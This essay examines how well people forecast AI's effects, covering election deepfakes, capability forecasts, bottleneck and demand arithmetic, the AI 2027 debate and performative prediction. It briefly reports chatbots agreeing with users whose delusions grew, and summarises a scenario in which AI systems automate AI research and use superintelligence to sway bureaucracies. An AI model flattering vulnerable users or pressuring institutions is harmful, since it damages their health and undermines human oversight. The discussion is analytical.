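In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and singled out AI-made content and elections. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls showed that the technology could already be used to try to influence an election.

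The audits that followed found much less AI deception than the warnings implied. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, examined every case in a database of election deepfakes kept by the magazine WIRED. Half of the 78 were not intended to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an actor or editing an old clip. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

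Neither audit measured votes or beliefs, and neither could count fakes that nobody detected. WIRED's list was not exhaustive, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that there was a flood of AI fakes in 2024, but much weaker on whether a well-timed fake affected a close local race.

The warnings may also have prompted precautions that helped prevent what they predicted. In February 2024 the US communications regulator declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal, and 20 technology companies signed a pact against deceptive election content. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the vote. Most of these requests were probably jokes, and the other users could have turned to a less restrictive image generator, so it's hard to attribute much of the outcome to the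 refusals.

While researchers were counting fakes, some people's delusions were growing over weeks of private conversation with chatbots that agreed with them. Journalists and psychiatrists began to document these cases in 2025. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million users. Any group that large includes many people who would be having such an episode anyway, and nobody yet knows how many of the 560,000 would have been well, or less ill, without the chatbot.

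A few people did anticipate that chatbots might cause delusions. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a 2023 editorial whether they would do so in people prone to psychosis. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that even short exposure to it produced powerful delusional thinking in normal people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a well-known inventory by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, came close. Its 21 risks included users trusting a humanlike system too much. The psychology was already available, but the people making prominent forecasts about AI mostly left it out of their interaction models.

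### Capability forecasts that failed

Forecasters of AI capabilities have also missed badly, so it would be unfair to contrast these cases with the smooth capability trends of the last two years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted, among other things, how soon AI would reach certain scores on four benchmarks. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that experts had on average given a probability of 24.6 percent to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, experts gave a median answer of 2030 and superforecasters 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, a result superforecasters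 had given a 2.3 percent chance.

Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast was 12.7 percent, and the actual score was 50.3 percent.

These errors concern how soon AI would pass a known milestone. Observers have also failed to foresee new kinds of system, much as a forecast about the telephone might leave out radio. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere notes that observers, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied advanced AI for years, generally failed to predict the rise of large language models. He suspects that AI forecasters often don't consider the right hypothesis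 at all.

Older technology forecasts were hardly better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half had arrived by then, although about 80 percent of those in computers and communication had. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95 percent of the estimates. Open Philanthropy (2017), a research and grant-making organisation, concludes that they were overconfident even if they meant only that most of the items were likely.

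*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not determine why from its data. It found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The tournament fits that pattern, since the experts expected AI to win the gold medal but put the date years too late.

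### Why famous misses give no error rate

How accurate past forecasts look depends on which ones are chosen. At a Stanford conference in 1994, the economist Nathan Rosenberg listed the telephone, radio, laser, computer, steam engine and video recorder as inventions whose social and economic impact contemporaries had misjudged, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. All six may be fair examples, but nobody compiles the dull forecasts that came true, so the list doesn't show how often forecasters were wrong. The choice of forecaster matters as much as the choice of invention. Dan Luu, who graded the published predictions of well-known futurists, scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent and the programmer Steve Yegge at 50 percent.

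The cases in this section are all famous because the forecast failed or the effect was a surprise, so they can show how forecasts of effects go wrong but not how often.

Vague wording makes it difficult to count how many forecasts came true, even with a complete list. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Few of the old forecasters stated a probability, which makes it hard to judge how well they did. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90 percent.

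Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. If a warning leads people to remove the danger, an auditor will record the forecast as wrong. Sempere notes that a forecaster could instead give the probability assuming nobody acts, but then nobody can score the forecast once someone does.

### Studies that count both kinds of prediction

To compare the accuracy of technical and social predictions fairly, a study needs a large set of both, collected before the collector knows which were right and scored by the same rule. Few studies come close to this. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Experts were hardly more accurate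 than non-experts, and people who predicted that things would stay the same were no more accurate than people who predicted change.

Wise's result is the most direct evidence that technologies' effects are harder to predict than the technologies themselves. The historian Jill Lepore came to a similar conclusion about a later set of predictions, made in 1968 about the following fifty years. As quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), she found that most of the expected machines now exist, but most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers over a network almost as universal as the telephone, but said he could not guess what this would do to the world. Lepore's evidence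 carries less weight than Wise's because she gives a general conclusion without a count.

Results are more mixed in the largest set of checked forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and Kahn and Wiener's book. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead. Researchers were able to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period from the predicted date, so an event predicted ten years ahead could happen up to three years early or late.

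| Subject | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

Forecasts about the economy succeeded half as often as forecasts about technology. Forecasts about population did slightly better than those about technology, probably because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. A societal outcome that is already largely determined by present conditions may therefore be easier to forecast than an invention.

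Mullins suggests that the economic forecasts may have done badly partly because 53 percent of them came from scenario exercises and games, which succeeded only 30 percent of the time across all subjects. Another 37 percent came from models, which succeeded 38 percent of the time, and 10 percent came from quantitative methods, which succeeded 48 percent of the time. If the economic forecasts had matched the average for their methods, about 35 percent would have succeeded, so the choice of methods can't explain much of the gap.

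A better reason for caution is that the study's totals don't match. The successes by subject add up to 147, but the counts by document and by method both come to 152. Even if all five missing successes belonged to the economy, its success rate would be 24 percent, still the lowest. The 91 economic forecasts also come from only eight documents, and forecasts in the same document tend to share assumptions and fail together. Open Philanthropy itself advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because the study treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen, which leads to odd verdicts on other kinds of forecasts.

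More important for the comparison with AI, Mullins sorted forecasts by subject and did not separate the effects of technology from everything else. A forecast of world output in 2000, for example, counts as an economic forecast, but it can fail because of an oil shock that has nothing to do with technology. Wise directly examined whether technology's effects are harder to predict than the technologies themselves, but for a period that ended in 1940. Mullins examined a related question using more recent forecasts. Together, their findings make it more likely than not that effects are harder to predict, but neither study can show how much harder they are to predict for AI.

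Long-range forecasts about society are not hopeless. Sempere cites a 2023 paper on political forecasts 25 years ahead, in which experts predicting slow-moving variables had a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. But if the events happen only 7 percent of the time, a forecaster who answers 7 percent to everything scores 0.065. Whether the experts had any insight therefore depends on how they compare with a simple rule like this.

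### What to check in a new forecast

The easiest check is whether a forecast is about effects at all. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure described what machines might be able to do, so predicting unemployment required a second forecast of what employers would do with them. A forecaster who predicts effects on jobs should list what else the worker does besides the task the AI system performs, and ask whether people will want more of the service once it is cheaper.

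It also helps to ask how people already get the result a new technology offers. Faked videos added little to elections partly because people could already put a misleading caption on a genuine video for free. For concerts delivered by telephone, a better substitute had yet to be invented. Forecasters can't name such a substitute in advance, but they can ask whether customers want the device itself, and be less confident in their forecast if customers only want what it delivers.

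A forecaster who starts from a list of expected uses will tend to miss effects like the chatbot delusions. To find them, the forecaster could ask who will use the system most heavily, for how long and in what state of mind, and then multiply even a tiny rate of harm by the number of users. Psychiatrists, teachers or fraud investigators may know the answers when AI researchers don't, and Østergaard didn't need inside knowledge of language models to ask his question two years early.

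A forecaster should write down a date, a quantity, a probability and what they expect to happen if nobody responds to the forecast. If the 2024 election warnings had included an estimate of how many fakes would appear or how large their effect would be, the audits could have been used to measure how wrong the warnings were.

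## From AI use to economic effects: adoption, bottlenecks and demand

A forecaster can write an economic interaction model as a few quantities combined by arithmetic, then change one at a time to see which affects the result most. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) compares gathering data on AI's effects without an explicit theory to collecting COVID samples without studying how epidemics spread.

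In a simple model of employment in one occupation, the number of workers depends on how much of their service people buy and how much labour each unit takes. AI reduces the labour per unit only in firms that adopt it, and only for the parts of the work it speeds up. If the price then falls, people may buy more.

In an imaginary country, each side's lawyers spend 100 hours on a dispute between small businesses: 60 on research and drafting, 20 on reading the other side's papers, and 20 in court or with the client.

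### When adoption pays

Suppose a junior lawyer spends five hours on a research memo, which costs the firm $500. An AI system writes the memo for $5, and a lawyer spends an hour checking it, which costs $100. The firm saves $395 unless the lawyer misses an invented court case, which would cost $20,000 in penalties and lost business. On average, the system saves money only if it adds less than about a 2 percent chance of such an error, since 395 / 20,000 ≈ 0.02. Making the system free would barely change that threshold, but if the error cost $200,000, the threshold would drop to 0.2 percent. For forecasting when these firms will adopt AI, the system's error rate and the cost of an error therefore matter far more than its price.

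An AI system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how badly it can fail. In the joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), researchers who disagree sharply about AI's future agree that a system can do a task well on average and still fail far worse than any person would in the worst case. They expect AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work, but think it may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance.

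Firms also need to know who will pay for a mistake. AI Frontiers points out that it is unclear under US law who is liable when an algorithm misses a tumour. A hospital that can't estimate its liability may delay using the algorithm even if the expected cost is small. Other rules restrict who may offer a service. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that US rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from using AI for legal help and deter firms from trying new ways to provide it.

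Even after people start using AI, it may do little of their work. In a presentation to the World Bank, Narayanan noted that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures date from 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use at 62 percent in May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. People could be starting to use AI that quickly while still using it for a small share of their working time, and the employment model depends on the share of work.

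Some delays in adoption are easy to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. Much of the delay had evidently come from making users choose the model from a menu. A forecaster who had treated the delay as a fixed feature of human behaviour would have been wrong within the year, though hospitals and courts can't be redesigned so easily.

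### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Bigger gains usually require firms to reorganise. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, and by less than historians had believed. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity much. Using steam well also required moving workers into factories, just as electricity later required rebuilding production lines and computers required changing how firms handled administration.

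While firms reorganise, their measured productivity can fall. Imagine a company of 100 people that sells $20 million of services a year. It takes ten of them off client work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI and train their colleagues. Sales drop to $18 million, so output per worker falls by 10 percent. The ten people have produced something valuable, but national accounts mostly leave out retraining and new procedures, even though they count purchased software as investment. If the redesign then raises output per worker to 15 percent above its original level, sales reach $23 million and measured productivity rises 28 percent from the year before.

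The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because its graph dips and then climbs. During the dip, measured productivity understates what firms are producing. Later it overstates how efficient they have become, because they are using procedures and skills that the statistics don't include as inputs.

How much AI raises productivity depends on which firms reorganise. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Michael Spence observes that technology, finance and professional services have embraced AI, while health care and construction, which employ far more people, have lagged. If that continues, he expects productivity to rise less.

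The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI because productivity growth is weak, but it can also be used too easily to explain away failure. Growth would be weak before a boom, but also if the new procedures didn't work and the company had lost a year of ten people's time. To tell these apart, a forecaster has to check whether firms are spending on reorganisation and whether those that reorganised early now produce more than similar firms that didn't.

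### Bottlenecks and the share of work that speeds up

Once a firm has adopted AI, the gain depends on how much of the work the system speeds up. Call that share of the original time *s*, and suppose the system makes it *k* times as fast. If the whole process used to take 1 unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *s* and the rest now takes *s*/*k*. The process as a whole is faster by a factor of

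> 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a process (*s* = 0.5) almost instantly, the whole process becomes only twice as fast. If it speeds up nine-tenths of the process by a factor of 10, the whole becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 times as fast.

| Share of the process sped up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
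| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If AI speeds up half of a process tenfold, the whole process runs about 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI another hundred times faster at that half raises the overall gain only to about 2.0, whereas extending the tenfold speed-up to 90 percent of the process raises it to about 5.3. The last few percent matter most when the AI is very fast, because increasing the share it speeds up from 90 to 99 percent raises the maximum overall gain from 10 to 100.

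The formula works only if time is measured the same way throughout, and the answer can depend heavily on whether the forecaster counts working hours or calendar time. In the imaginary dispute, research and drafting take 60 of the lawyers' 100 hours. If AI makes them ten times as fast, the total falls to 6 + 20 + 20 = 46 hours. But if the dispute lasts 50 weeks, with five spent on research and drafting and most of the rest on waiting for the court, the same AI shortens it only to 45.5 weeks. The client may then pay half as much but wait almost as long for a verdict.

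The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, which Curl and colleagues doubt for American litigation. Each side wants to beat the other, so when both can produce documents more easily, both produce more of them. Their example is discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. When documents became digital, lawyers used the greater volume to impose heavier burdens on their opponents, and costs did not fall. If both sides in our dispute file three times as many pages, drafting takes 18 hours, reading takes 60 and the remaining work still takes 20. The total is 98 hours, so nearly all of the saving is lost. The lawyers could have AI read the papers too, but Curl and colleagues argue that lawyers and judges still need time to understand the material, which limits how fast a case can go without losing adequate oversight.

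Earlier technology may already have sped up the parts of a job that are easiest to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when they study how organisations work, they repeatedly find that AI improves steps computers had already made quick, while regulation or some other outside constraint keeps the other steps slow. Suppose two steps once took 50 hours each, and older software cut one of them to 10. If AI then did that step instantly, the total would fall from 60 hours to 50, making the job 1.2 times as fast.

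Something similar can happen across a whole economy. AI Frontiers describes Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that resist productivity gains take up a growing share of spending. If AI makes software and manufactured goods much cheaper but barely affects nursing and teaching, nursing and teaching will make up more of the economy, and average productivity will grow slowly no matter how quickly the other industries improve.

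Much of the dispute among economists over AI's effect on growth is about whether *s*, the share of work AI can do, stays fixed. Cunningham complains that well-known academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, effectively keep it fixed by assuming that AI will not improve. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia places tasks on a continuous scale of difficulty that AI gradually moves up. In his view, diagnosing a patient is a harder version of transcribing a recording, and more computing power and data will eventually be enough for both. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed *s* will look reasonable for years and then fail badly, because each additional percentage point of work that AI takes on raises the ceiling by more than the one before.

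### Demand decides the direction

Faster work reduces the number of workers only if people don't buy much more of the service. The *price elasticity of demand*, *e*, measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price. If *e* is 1.5, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity by about 1.5 percent.

Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit and the price halves with it. If *e* is constant, the quantity sold changes by a factor of 0.5^(−e). Employment is the quantity multiplied by the labour per unit, so it changes by a factor of

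> 0.5 × 0.5^(−e) = 0.5^(1−e)

| Elasticity *e* | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubles | no change |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The AI system and the extent of its adoption are the same in all three rows, but employment falls in one and rises in another. Testing the system would not have helped to predict whether employment would rise or fall. Radiologists, whom AI was supposed to replace, may be a real example, since faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans.

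This simple formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to the labour needed per unit. That happens only if labour is the firm's whole cost, or its other costs fall equally, and if competition forces firms to pass on the saving. If labour makes up 60 percent of the cost, halving it lowers the price by 30 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the quantity then rises by 71 percent, which doesn't offset the halving of labour per unit, so employment falls by 15 percent instead of rising by 41 percent. For employment to grow in this example, *e* would have to be above about 1.9. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, the price stays the same and employment halves, whatever the elasticity.

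The union and the employers' federation in the dispute over retraining disagree about whether firms pass on the saving and how large *e* is. The labour ministry could make some progress by checking how much the firms compete and whether past price cuts brought in many customers.

Past price cuts are an imperfect guide, however, because elasticity need not stay constant when the price falls a long way. The first cut in legal fees might bring in thousands of small firms that could not afford to sue before, but once every firm with a grievance can afford a lawyer, further cuts will bring in hardly anyone. The formula also holds incomes, wages, quality and the prices of rival services constant, and assumes that extra units of output need as much human labour as existing ones. It covers only one occupation, so it leaves out the jobs created in others when clients spend the money they save from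 lower legal fees.

### Putting adoption, bottlenecks and demand together

Suppose firms that handle a share *a* of the disputes adopt AI, and the market price follows the average labour per dispute, *h*. Then

> h = (1 − a) + a × ((1 − s) + s/k)

and employment changes by a factor of h^(1−e). For the lawyers, *s* is 0.6. The table leaves out the extra filings and keeps the assumption that labour is the only cost.

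| Firms adopting | Work sped up | How much faster | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 10 times | −8% | +9% |
| 30% | 60% | Instant | −9% | +10% |
| 30% | 90% | 10 times | −13% | +15% |
| 100% | 60% | 10 times | −32% | +47% |

Making the AI instant instead of ten times as fast changes employment by about 1 percentage point. Extending the AI from 60 to 90 percent of the work changes it by about 5 points, and full adoption changes it by 24 points or more. The elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on *e* and *a* before estimating exactly how fast the next model will be at drafting.

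This ranking is specific to the example. Where every firm has already adopted AI, *a* no longer matters and *s* becomes more important. But in other cases, too, varying each number across the range that seems plausible shows which one changes the result most.

### Two views of how fast it will happen

These formulas give the size of a change but not its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued with forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research organisation, about how quickly *a* and *s* will rise. In April 2025 the forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person.

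In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They argue that every step between a capability and its economic effect has its own speed limit. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because developers had to test them on real roads and, for safety, could expand the tests only gradually. Legal and organisational change may be slower still, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

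On this view, rapid progress in AI research doesn't bring rapid economic change, because an AI system can't remove external limits by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tell readers not to become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or more sceptical when one impresses. They have kept to this view as capabilities have grown. In May 2026, writing with three co-authors in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they criticised Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system for $916, but accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. That same month, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they repeated their argument that AI's effects on jobs will be slow. They made an exception for deliberate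 harm, which doesn't depend on wide adoption.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the AI 2027 team's reply to the original essay, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. A hospital needs months of meetings, a large budget and staff training to adopt software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot can just type in a question. The reply also argues that users can fit AI systems into existing work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, because the systems are general and in some ways resemble people.

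In their account, the most important adopters are the AI companies, followed by government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own products. If AI systems take over AI research, the companies could reach superintelligence before most hospitals have finished deliberating about whether to adopt AI. They could then use it to overcome other obstacles, including by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

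### What they agree on, and how each answers the other

The two groups expect similar things in the near term. In their joint statement for Asterisk, they agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until *strong AGI* arrives, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually, and they think the people who did those tasks will probably be able to switch to others. They also agree that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and that the effects will be far from normal if companies do develop and deploy it within the decade.

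The bottleneck formula helps explain why they can agree about the near term and disagree so much about what follows. While AI does 50 or even 90 percent of a process, the rest limits the gain. Strong AGI could by definition do all of it, so *s* would approach 1 and the ceiling would disappear. The demand formula would also stop working. Under that formula, employment soars if *e* is above 1 and labour per unit falls towards zero, but this holds only if the extra customers need human workers. The joint statement notes that strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so it could serve those customers instead.

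The disagreement is over whether AI companies can build strong AGI mostly by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. The AI Futures Project answers that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars took reflect how inefficiently today's systems learn from data, which could improve. That is a good reply to the claim that learning must be slow, but it doesn't address the time needed to prove a system safe. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a fleet that learned quickly must drive an enormous distance before anyone can show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

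The argument about aggressive adopters also holds better in some industries than in others. A translation agency that automates early can take its rivals' customers within months, and a new agency has no old procedures to reorganise. But a reckless hospital can't easily take a careful one's patients when both need the same licence, and a law firm that works faster still has to wait for the judge. The AI Futures Project would reply that officials use AI too, and that rules can change. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", since they think outside limits on AI should exist. If governments removed those limits, adoption could be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, even if they are right about what causes delay.

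The two sides also read the evidence on current use differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Figures this far apart must come from different questions or samples of doctors, and neither measures how much of a doctor's work has changed.

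Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen have moved their dates back since they published the AI 2027 scenario. In the joint statement of November 2025, they gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 earlier. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, even about their direction, as he later conceded. That is a reason to take his forecasts of AI research more seriously than his forecasts of what governments and bureaucracies will do with the results.

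### Observations that would separate the two views

Ordinary economic data will not soon distinguish the normal-technology view from that of AI 2027. At a workshop in July 2025, proponents of both spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. The journalist Derek Thompson cited average GDP growth and low unemployment in support of the normal-technology view, but AI 2027 also expects both before strong AGI.

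The share of AI research that AI systems carry out looks more promising. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. But by the bottleneck formula, automating half the research can at most double its speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a speedup without changing their minds.

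A better test is how much the whole research process speeds up as the human share of the work approaches zero. If AI companies hand over nearly all of their research and progress hardly accelerates, *AI 2027* is wrong about the step that the rest of its forecast depends on. If progress becomes many times faster, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to show that limits outside AI research still hold back the economy. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

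For a labour ministry, adoption in regulated industries may be more useful to watch. If hospitals reorganised around AI within two or three years of a new capability, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the pace of change, even if AI never automated its own research. Slow adoption in hospitals would support their view but would be only weak evidence against AI 2027, whose forecast doesn't depend on hospitals changing quickly.

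## How people, institutions and other AI agents respond

The employment formula accounts for only one reaction to AI, which is that customers may buy more when prices fall. It treats everything else, such as the cost of an error or the share of firms that adopt AI, as a fixed number estimated from past behaviour. But judges can raise penalties, criminals can pick new targets, and workers who read the forecast can retrain. A model that closely fits ten years of data may still make wrong predictions once the people it describes change their behaviour.

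### Relations that hold only under the old rules

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976, in an argument economists call the Lucas critique. To advise governments, economists at the time predicted the results of a new policy using relations estimated from past data, such as how much of a tax cut households spend. Lucas objected that these relations come from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

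The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the 1960s US unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. But the relation probably depended on the inflation being unexpected. When prices rise unexpectedly, wages lag behind, so firms earn more per sale and hire more people. If a government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers come to expect it and bargain for matching pay, and the extra hiring stops. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, partly because of oil shocks. Forecasts based on the old relation would have been badly wrong.

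A labour ministry deciding whether to pay for retraining could make the mistake of assuming that past unemployment records will still hold under the new policy. Suppose its records show that dismissed customer-service agents find new work in five months on average, and it now plans to pay them a year's wages while they retrain. Some agents will turn down jobs they would otherwise have accepted, so they will be out of work for longer. The five-month average is accurate for people who were not offered this pay, in years when call centres closed one at a time and their rivals were still hiring. Those rivals would not be hiring if AI led all call centres to cut staff together.

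Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology, and use them to predict how people would behave under new rules. That is harder with AI, which changes the technology and may change preferences too. The critique doesn't imply that every past relation will stop holding, though. People may keep their habits through a small or brief change in policy, and a relation that has held through several changes of rules is more trustworthy than one estimated under a single set. For each relation in a draft model, a forecaster should ask what rules and expectations people were acting under, and whether they would behave the same way under the new ones.

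### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as the 2024 warnings about election fakes may have done.

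Suppose the ministry's economists forecast each year how many thousand customer-service agents AI will put out of work. If nobody retrains, the number is 10. The ministry sizes its retraining programme to the forecast, *f*, and for every thousand agents in the forecast, the programme moves 500 into other jobs before they lose their own. The number who actually lose their jobs, *y*, is then

> y = 10 − 0.5f

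If the economists forecast 10 thousand job losses, 5 thousand people lose their jobs, so the forecast appears to have been wrong by half. If they lower the next year's forecast to 5 thousand, the ministry retrains fewer people and 7.5 thousand lose their jobs. The *self-consistent* forecast is the one that comes true after people have reacted to it. Setting *y* equal to *f* gives 10 / 1.5, or about 6.7 thousand.

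In this case the economists would reach 6.7 by repeatedly using the last outcome as the next forecast. If the ministry reacted more strongly, so that *y* = 10 − 1.2*f*, the self-consistent forecast would be 10 / 2.2, or about 4.5, but the same procedure would produce forecasts that move further and further from it.

| Year | Forecast, response −0.5 | Outcome | Forecast, response −1.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
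| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5.2 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 3.76 | 5.49 |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by the strength of the response. With a response of 0.5 the distance halves every year, and with 1.2 it grows by a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for statistical models that a company repeatedly refits to new data. The process settles if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in people's behaviour, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these conditions fails, the process may never settle.

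Smaller corrections can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a method that prevents large jumps between successive versions of a model. If the economists facing the strong response moved their forecast only halfway towards the last outcome, it would go from 5 to 4.5 to 4.55 and stay close to that value.

### Why a stable prediction may not be the best one

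Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if refitting it to the outcomes it causes would not change it. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error once its influence on outcomes is taken into account. The same model meets both definitions in the ministry's case, where a forecast of 6.7 is exactly right, but the stable and optimal models can differ when outcomes are uncertain, because a forecaster can reduce errors by making people more predictable.

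Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the example can be adapted to a school. Suppose each pupil in one class has a 70 percent chance of passing an exam, and each pupil in another has a 30 percent chance. The school announces a predicted chance for each pupil, and the prediction affects how hard the pupil works. The pupil's real chance rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 percent, and falls by 1 point for every 10 points it is below.

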